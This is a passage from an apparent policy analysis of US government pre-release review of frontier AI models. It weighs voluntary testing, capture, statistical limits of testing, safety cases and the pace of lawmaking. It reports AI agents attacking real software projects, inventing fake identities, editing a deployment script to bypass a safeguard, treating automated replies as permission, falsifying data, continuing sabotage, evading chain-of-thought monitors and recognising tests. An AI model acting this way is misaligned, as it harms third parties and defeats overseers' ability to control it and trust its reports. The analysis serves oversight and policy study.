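The government did stop a model in June, which is an obvious objection to this criticism. Officials could presumably use export controls again if a review turned up something alarming, and every company knows this. A developer might also delay a release to protect itself, since ignoring a federal warning would look very bad in court if the model later hurt someone.

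The June episode is good evidence that the government can act, but not that it acts on test results. The legal basis was doubtful, the order applied only to foreign nationals, and the testing centre had little influence on the decision. Fear of a lawsuit is also a weaker deterrent when test results are secret, because a victim would first have to find out that there had been a warning.

Independent evaluators don't make up for the limits of the federal review. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted the work of outside evaluation firms, but according to the AP story, the companies can limit these firms' access or dispense with them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asks in the same story what role government testing has if companies are also being told to set up their own evaluations, a question the White House accord doesn't settle.

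### The case for keeping the review voluntary

The administration's allies argue that cooperation gets results sooner than regulation. The agencies had a framework within 60 days of the order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, calls a voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Cooperation can also improve the tests, because a company has more reason to lend its engineers and explain odd behaviour if it sees the government as a partner. If it fears a penalty, it might send its lawyers and hand over the minimum.

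They also worry about falling behind foreign competitors. Trump had postponed an earlier version of the order because he feared it could weaken the country's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the AP in *Trump signs executive order*. Sacks has warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hold back innovation, whichever agency runs it. A compulsory scheme would also give the federal government more sensitive information, and the Congressional Research Service notes that attackers could target the model details and cyber-threat data stored there.

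These are good arguments for having started with a voluntary system but weaker ones for keeping it, because it works quickly only while companies want to cooperate. A company has the most reason to stop cooperating when a finding threatens an expensive launch, which is when the government would most need its help.

A different kind of objection is **regulatory capture**, in which regulation ends up serving the industry it is meant to control. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He was attacking the company's role in state regulation, before the federal review existed, but the same objection can be made to mandatory testing. Smaller companies may be unable to afford the compliance staff, secure facilities and delayed launches that large companies can, so a safety rule could protect incumbents from competition. OpenAI has urged the government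 to give CAISI more money and responsibility, which fits Sacks's theory, though a company sincerely worried about its own models would do the same.

A high threshold would remove much of the problem. Few start-ups, for example, would come near the default spending and revenue thresholds in Lieu's bill. A newcomer that did reach the threshold would still face the review with less experience than OpenAI or Google.

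The present system also has a capture problem. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were allowed to comment on draft rules that smaller companies couldn't read. They may have seen only an early or partial draft, because Semafor's sources said on August 4 that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the framework's details. Anthropic has also promised computing power to government testers, an offer that a body with $10 million a year may find hard to refuse. Sacks's concern seems to support published thresholds and publicly funded testing more than it supports keeping the review voluntary.

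### The complaint about unpublished discretion

Some critics worry more that officials can use the review however they like than that it is weak. Allen (2026) presents Protect Democracy's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress or the public. He also thinks an administration that has retaliated against AI companies doesn't deserve blind trust.

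The withheld messages about trusted partners support the claim about customers. The claim about releases goes further than the evidence, because no public record shows officials using the review itself to block a model. Against Anthropic, they used export controls. Allen also objects that the framework has no legal basis. A truly voluntary programme hardly needs one, so the strength of this objection depends on the evidence that companies can't really refuse.

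Five Democratic senators made a more commercial argument in a letter on August 3. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that a "black-box" process could push companies and governments towards Chinese models, because customers want a supplier that Washington won't suddenly cut off. The senators fear that the lack of clear rules will make the United States lose its lead, the same outcome the administration fears from regulation.

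De Mooy turns the complaint into a test. She thinks that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, but that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model covered?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
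5. What will the public be told, and when?

In late November, the public could answer only part of the second question. The order sets a 30-day limit, but De Mooy points out that GPT-5.6's restricted rollout left it unclear when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension, and what happens when they end. She considers the third question the most neglected. Early access is valuable to a business, and she expects that researchers, smaller companies and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for it.

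In *Locked Down*, Leicht worries about where such arrangements lead. He expects governments to take much more control of frontier AI because the security risks are real, and he doesn't think principled objections will stop them. In his account, the process starts when officials with no specific legal authority tell developers they would like a say in security decisions. The developers agree, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them.

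Security officials then ask harder questions, such as whether a rival could copy a model by querying it or steal it from a poorly protected data centre. Companies can usually answer only with probabilities, which won't satisfy an intelligence agency, so each question becomes a reason for tighter control. Leicht argues that this control could last, because AI depends on large, visible infrastructure and the government could use advanced AI to monitor everyone else's chips and models.

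The later steps are speculative, and the government did restore Anthropic's models within three weeks. But Leicht notes that such interventions are often only partly reversed and have some lasting effect. The June episode fits this fairly well, since Anthropic got its models back after promising the government earlier access to new ones and technical staff to work with its testers. Nothing public suggests that officials planned this as a way to gain control, and Leicht doesn't see malice in it.

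He accepts some security measures but wants the power shared between civilian and intelligence agencies, between Congress and the executive, and between the government and outside organisations. The current review does badly on all three. The NSA's director sets the threshold and applies it while the civilian testing centre only advises, Congress has passed no law governing the process, and outside evaluators can work only as long as the companies allow it.

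A review can be both too weak and too discretionary. A bad test result would give officials almost no power to act, but they have a great deal of power that they can use without one. A model that alarmed the testers could still be released on schedule. Yet officials could block the best product of a company that had fallen out of favour by sending a letter that gave no details of the danger.

### Which reforms answer both complaints

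Some proposed reforms would make the review stronger, some would limit officials' discretion, and a few would do both.

| Reform | Makes the review stronger? | Limits discretion? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the triggers and yearly results | Somewhat, by exposing gaps | Yes |
| Require written reasons and allow appeals | Not by itself | Yes |
| Allow release once the review period ends | No | Yes |
| Give CAISSI more money | Somewhat | No |
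| Define CAISSI's role in law | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Make testing mandatory but keep the criteria secret | Yes | No, adds to it |
| Publish hazard levels with required safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Move CAISSI's leaders to the White House | Possibly | No, adds to it |

More funding is probably the easiest reform to agree on, but Congress has been considering fairly small amounts. Transformer reports that the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee took up in June, would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That is still about a quarter of the British budget. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million and have the centre oversee licensed private auditors. Developers would have to hire an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations, so the fifth premise would still hold.

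A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs deals with the first premise and part of the fourth. As Kornbluh describes it, testers assigned by the government would check models before release or broad internal use. Companies could then no longer pick lenient testers. Covering internal use would bring the review closer to the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Whether the bill would reduce officials' discretion depends on how openly they choose the testers and the standards.

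Senator Mark Kelly's framework probably comes closest to answering both complaints. Kornbluh reports that technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Developers would know the rules in advance, and officials would find it harder to invent new ones for a company they disliked. But the agencies would need a way to measure how likely a model is to escape human control, which is much harder to test than whether it can hack.

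The two groups of critics would still disagree about what should happen on day 31 if the testers haven't finished. De Mooy would let the company release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Someone worried mainly about loss of control would want the government to hold the model back, as the FDA does with a drug it hasn't approved. Hazard levels might allow a compromise, with release as the default for most models and delay for those at the highest level. Officials could then hold back a dangerous model without gaining the same power over every other model.

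## What testing before release can and cannot show

The power to hold back the most dangerous models helps only if testers can recognise those models before they do damage. Congress could fix most of what the critics complain about by making the review mandatory, multiplying CAISSI's budget by ten and letting it block a release. But the review would still happen just before release, and testers would still have to predict how a model will behave in millions of uses from a much smaller number of tests.

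### Danger before release

A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because the model mainly responsible was still in internal testing. It also wouldn't have fixed the faulty test environments that led to Anthropic's three breaches.

Government testing can go wrong in a similar way. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*. The testers gave the agents live internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do for a real attacker. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

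In the most serious case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI has several times CAISI's funding, so a bigger budget alone wouldn't make this kind of test safe.

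Waiting until release to review a model matters most when the company uses that model to help build the next one. When no people are involved, this process is called recursive self-improvement. A mistake by an agent that answers customers' questions can usually do only limited harm, but an agent that prepares training data or maintains safety tests can pass a flaw on to the next model and weaken the test that should have caught it. Reviewers who receive the next model months later may never learn what the earlier one changed.

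AISI tests how models behave when asked to help with safety research in a simulated AI company. It found no case of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sabotaging the research unprompted. In an earlier study, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

These results are mildly reassuring about deliberate sabotage, but overeagerness may be the more common problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes a simulation based on 54,218 past internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra edited the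 deployment script to allow an exception and tried again.

A check at release is still worth having, as long as it isn't the only one. Release can expose a model to millions of people, some of whom will try hard to misuse it, and a developer that publishes the weights can't take them back.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers run an agent 300 times, each run is independent, and the agent never does anything dangerous. If its chance of failing on each run is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, the agent would fail about 10,000 times in a million similar runs.

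The true number could also be zero, and testers can't tell the two apart from 300 runs. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, so testers would need roughly three million clean runs to get it down to one in a million. A 1% limit may be good enough for exaggerating how well a task went, but not for attacking another company's network.

Small samples can miss rare behaviour. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. With 300 runs, Apollo would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). A random sample of 300 of them would have missed all three breaches more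 than 99% of the time. The breaches also needed a misconfigured environment, so their frequency is weak evidence of how often breaches would happen elsewhere.

The calculation assumes that future runs resemble the tests, but the tests aren't a random sample of real use. Testers choose the tasks, while users bring longer or stranger ones and connect the model to tools that nobody tested. A model might behave well on all 300 test tasks and fail nearly every time in a situation that none of them covered. Tests can also overstate how often a model fails in ordinary use, because testers often pick unusually difficult cases. Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

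Tests of ability have a related problem. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but couldn't successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI then built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

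On December 1, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both compromised its hardened cyber range in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the older model's median time as 42.6 hours, so testers who stopped each run after a day would have recorded a failure at least half the time. AISI's targets differed from Irregular's, and its network had no human defenders. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than intended. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but they show why a reviewer should be careful about concluding that a model can't do something because it didn't do it in a test.

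### The September simulation

UK AISI's September study of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a finding can depend on the test. After seeing agents attack real open-source projects, AISI simulated similar circumstances. Astra received a hard cybersecurity challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models generated the response to every command, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off.

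These simulations produced the attack rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the still older GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, but AISI gave it a smaller set of tests. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

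Clearer instructions made a large difference. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% and the 29.2% presumably come from different sets of runs, so neither is a fixed property of the model. Even two attacks in 500 runs would be a lot for an agent that companies use millions of times.

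Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. No user could have authorised an attack on a stranger's software, even with a clearer reply.

AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that no real people were involved, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. That would be only partly reassuring, because a model can get this judgement wrong. In one of Anthropic's breaches, Mythos 5 correctly recognised that it was on the live internet, then decided that it was in a simulation and carried on.

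OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models in the reverse order. The company took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, outside the assignment. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. A regulator who saw only this test would conclude that Astra was much safer than Sol, the opposite of what they would conclude from AISI's test alone.

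Both results could be accurate. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, so Astra may have learned to leave nearby infrastructure alone but not other people's software. OpenAI warns that a zero in the planted-target test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A review that relied on a single behavioural test, especially one the developer had chosen, could easily miss a problem like this.

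### Later changes and groups of agents

A test result applies to the version tested, but developers keep changing their models. AISI ran Zero Energy on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI says it released the model with stricter safeguards, so in this case the change probably made the model safer.

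Other changes may increase the risk. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that runs continuously has more chances to overstep than one that answers a request and stops, even if the weights are identical. A developer could also train the model further, connect it to new tools or give it wider permissions.

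A review of one model working alone can also miss what happens when several agents interact. In AISI's July incident, one agent left public messages on the coding site GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Agents in later runs found accounts it had left behind and used them. The 300-run calculation assumes that runs are independent, but here one agent's failure made it easier for the next to fail. A group of agents can also combine abilities that no single agent has.

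Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has started to measure this behaviour. In one test, an agent doing a browsing task can reach a simulated message board that contains improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol used the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra used it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests don't cover communication between agents working for the same user, though it has already noticed this in internal testing.

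### What testing has achieved

Despite these limits, testing has found dangers, and developers have acted on some of the findings. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and describing its work accurately (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

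Tests also affected how OpenAI handled the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that the model had hacking abilities at the highest level of the company's risk scale. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules, almost four weeks before release.

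Government testers have found problems too. In 2025, the American centre discovered two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use websites for its user. Its testers combined these flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking challenges, and all of them cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

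Repeated testing can also improve safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The testers still eventually got past every system's safeguards.

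Testing is much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. This supports having a review that can stop a release, but a model that passes could still be dangerous.

The record supports testing in general more strongly than it supports a government check at release. OpenAI's own tests led to the cancelled launch and the August pause, and the pause came while the company was still developing the model. The American centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version. AISI found Astra's behaviour before release, but OpenAI launched the model anyway, relying on its safeguards and on other tests in which Astra did better than its predecessor. Outside testers are still important because they may think of tests that the developer didn't.

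### Additions to a release review

**Reviewing training and internal use** would close the timing gap. Before training there is no model to test, so examiners would have to assess the company. They could check whether its isolated environments are secure, who can stop a training run, and how quickly. Before internal use, they could also test the model itself. OpenAI now does a version of this. A model must pass tests before staff can use it widely, and its use is restricted at first.

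That is still the company's own check, and its formal commitments are narrower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk process to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. A government could require an earlier review by law, but it would have to choose which of a developer's many intermediate versions to examine, because reviewing all of them would be impractical. A reasonable compromise might be to review the first version that gets broad access to company systems, then repeat the review after any large jump in ability.

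**Embedded evaluators** with nearly an employee's access could see failed tests, monitoring alerts and changes to a model as they happen, including things an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. By comparison, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. Apollo found frequent signs that the model recognised the tests, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

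A few examiners can't follow thousands of agents, so they would depend on the company's monitoring software for much of what they saw. Examiners who work beside a company's staff every day may also become reluctant to embarrass them. Paying the examiners from public funds and letting them report directly to a regulator would reduce that reluctance but not remove it.

**Continuous audit** would address changes after the review and differences between tests and real use. Auditors would repeatedly check activity records and safeguards while the model is working, and could look across many agents at once. OpenAI already runs automated monitoring on all of Astra's tool use, inside and outside the company, which would give auditors a lot to examine.

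The monitoring may become less reliable, however. It depends partly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. If this trend continues, the company expects to be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. An audit also finds many problems only after they have happened, so its value depends on how quickly someone can intervene.

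**Safety cases** are meant to keep people from inferring too much from tests that find no failures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including inside the company. An ordinary test report might only list the failures that testers found, whereas a safety case has to give reasons for thinking the system is safe.

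For the agent in the Saturday night scenario, the main claim might be that it can't cause serious damage outside the company's network. The developer would support this with smaller claims, for instance that the agent has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect an attempt to find one, and that someone on duty could stop the agent within minutes. Each claim needs its own evidence. If the company later gave the agent internet access or ran a thousand copies together, reviewers could see which claims no longer held.

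The easiest safety case to make is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a system has no offensive cyber capabilities. A developer could hardly use that template for GPT-6 Astra, which can break into a well-defended network. The developer would have to argue that the model won't misuse the ability or that safeguards will stop it from doing so, and both claims are harder to prove.

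A safety case can also be convincing but wrong, especially if the company that wants to release the model writes it. If isolation fails once in 100 attempts, monitoring misses one attempt in 100, and the two failures are unrelated, an agent would get past both once in 10,000 attempts. But a model skilled enough to escape its isolation may also be better than average at avoiding the monitor, and one configuration error could disable both. Reviewers would therefore need to attack the safeguards together, using the most capable version of the model, in an environment that doesn't rely on those safeguards to contain it.

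## Whether lawmaking and rulemaking can keep up

An AI company can bring in embedded evaluators or write a safety case whenever it likes, but a government that wants to require either one has to pass a statute, and an agency usually has to write detailed rules under it. Many critics doubt that this can happen fast enough. They argue that frontier models' abilities change materially in the time it takes to make a rule, and that drafters fit the rule to the models they can study, so by the time it takes effect, it governs systems that are no longer the most dangerous.

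The argument is first about speed, which researchers have tried to measure, and then about drafting, which lawmakers can improve.

### How far models move while a rule is pending

If an ability doubles every *T* months and a rule takes *L* months to take effect, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*T*) in that time. The table uses METR's time horizon as the measure of ability.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
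|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 64 times | About 300 times |

The first and last columns come from the same data. In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon's doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months is close to the later estimates from UK AISI and Anthropic. The newest estimate is slightly faster, at 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes it to a report in The Information, which also said that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

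On these figures, the length of the federal review is a minor problem. Models improve by perhaps a fifth in 30 days, and by a factor of only about 1.7 over the 90 days in Trump's abandoned draft. They improve much more in the extra 18 months if a rule takes two years to make instead of six months.

The measurements are rough. When METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, mostly because the tasks had changed. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) said that the uncertainty in a model's horizon is often a factor of two in either direction, and that none of its tasks took longer than 30 hours. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

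At a four-month doubling time, if METR has overrated today's models by a factor of two, rulemakers have only four extra months. An error in the doubling time matters far more because it compounds.

METR has since tried to raise the ceiling of its evaluations. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published results from a new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

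This supports a common criticism of the trend, that it describes work a computer can mark automatically. Developers can train models on such work by reinforcement learning, so models may improve at it unusually fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found a clear acceleration since 2024 but cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter task lengths than the benchmarks do. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

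Naam's point is a good reason not to expect models to run whole research projects on the schedule the chart implies. It applies less to hacking, where success is easy to judge because the agent either gets into the network or doesn't. Hacking, the ability that triggers federal review, is therefore probably improving faster than many others.

### Whether the pace is itself increasing

The table assumes a constant doubling time, but METR's other November report suggests that lawmakers may have less time than this implies. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that by October the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main statistic, that scores on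 Anthropic's capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of AI companies' models.

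Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the best objection to the published part, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. If that jump explains part of the rise, the underlying rate is only about 1.4 times the old one. METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, includes that figure. If Ord's figure also applied to time horizons, which are a different measure from the index, it would still shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

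The episode also shows that a threshold can fall behind even when no legislature is involved. Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI helps it make two years of progress in one, and planned to have stronger security and monitoring by then. In August it reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. By November Anthropic was telling investors that it had crossed the threshold and was still evaluating the implications.

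### Why a longer horizon is not a proportional rise in danger

The horizon measures how hard a task a model can complete, not how long it can operate alone, so a 64-fold longer horizon doesn't make a model 64 times as dangerous. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) added that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work AI can automate, partly because the remaining failures tend to be harder to fix. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software tasks.

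A model's chance of completing a task can't exceed 100%, so a longer horizon can multiply that chance less when it is already high. Suppose an attack would take an expert 40 hours, and a model with a 10-hour horizon has a 20% chance of completing it. On a simple version of the curve METR fits, making the horizon eight times as long raises that chance to about 67%, and making it 64 times as long raises it to 94%, less than five times the original. For an attack that would take an expert 4,000 hours, the same 64-fold increase raises the chance from about 0.25% to 14%. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that most of the new danger lies in tasks that used to be practically impossible, which the drafters of an older rule would have had the least reason to cover.

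Danger also depends on what a model tends to do, what it can reach and how well its targets defend themselves. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's test with a planted target but worse in UK AISI's simulation. A rule requiring good isolation could reduce the danger even while the horizon keeps growing.

### How an agency makes a rule

Once Congress has granted the authority, a rule that goes through notice and comment usually takes these steps:

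1. The agency studies the problem, drafts a proposal and, for a significant rule, estimates the costs and benefits.
2. White House budget officials review a significant proposal, normally for up to 90 days.
3. The agency publishes it and takes comments, typically for 30 to 60 days.
4. Staff read the comments, answer the important ones and revise the text. If they change it so much that the public couldn't have seen the new version coming, they have to propose it again.
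5. The White House reviews the final version, again for up to 90 days.
6. The agency publishes the rule, which generally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 if it is a major rule.
7. Opponents can sue, and a court may suspend the rule while it hears the case.

If the White House took all the time it is allowed and the agency accepted comments for 60 days, the waiting periods for a major rule would total 300 days, not counting the time the agency spends writing the rule. If models' time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow more than fivefold in those 300 days.

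In practice, writing a rule takes longer than the required waiting periods. The Government Accountability Office examined 16 significant rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. In 2012 it reported that workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average. The 16 rules are too few to represent all rulemaking, and an agency in a hurry might be much faster. But at a four-month doubling time, four years would mean growth by a factor of 4,096. The trend may well break before then, so this is not a forecast, but writing a rule at that pace around a particular model's abilities is clearly futile.

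Recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for agencies to regulate frontier AI under old statutes. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides questions of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. An agency that stretched a general statute to cover frontier models would risk losing years of work in court. Kornbluh adds that agencies were slow and prone to industry influence even before these rulings.

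Agencies can act quickly when they already have legal authority and are exempt from the usual procedure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 on a loophole that had let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Export-control rules are largely exempt from notice and comment. Agencies also needed only 60 days to write the August framework for pre-release review, because it is voluntary. Compulsory safety rules for frontier models would first need a statute, which does not yet exist.

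### The legal calendar

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If models' time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow about 25-fold over that period. Yet the law's best-known duty, to report a safety incident within 72 hours, would make just as much sense for the newer models. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028, and the delay will matter more there if lawmakers specify now what auditors must look for.

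AI development overtook the European Union's AI Act while it was still a draft. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators were able to add them before the Act passed, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

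In July the EU also postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported. These duties mainly cover AI in regulated products and in uses such as hiring and credit, so the postponement has little effect on loss of control of a frontier model.

Congress is further behind. It had passed no federal AI law when it left for the midterm elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September on the FRONTIER Act, with new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November the bill's lead sponsor was still rewriting it. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and sponsors will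 have to reintroduce them.

Congress can pass a law in days when its leaders agree, so legislative procedure explains little of this delay. The journalists Sanger and Volz point out that no single committee is in charge of AI, which is at once a technology, military and employment issue. They also quote Michael Garcia, a former CISA official, who says technology executives have called the president to object to possible new policies, some of which were then changed or dropped. Committee rivalry may continue, since some incoming House committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues.

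The Congress that sits from January will be more favourable to regulation, with Democrats holding at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill needs 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks this is probably achievable. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, 31 Republican representatives would have to vote for it. He expects that to be very hard, and Trump remains president until January 2029. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will grow about 85-fold between the start of December 2026 and the end of his term.

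Wiblin suggests ways around a veto. Congress could put money for CAISSI into a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection might win enough Republican votes to override a veto. Committees could also summon company staff to testify under oath, which requires no new law and could begin in January. None of these measures would let CAISSI block a release, but incident reports and sworn testimony would give the government more warning.

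### What the federal proposals would do

Four proposals would go beyond the voluntary review. According to reporting from November, only the first had been formally introduced as a bill. The others were a discussion draft, an outline and a framework, so their details may change.

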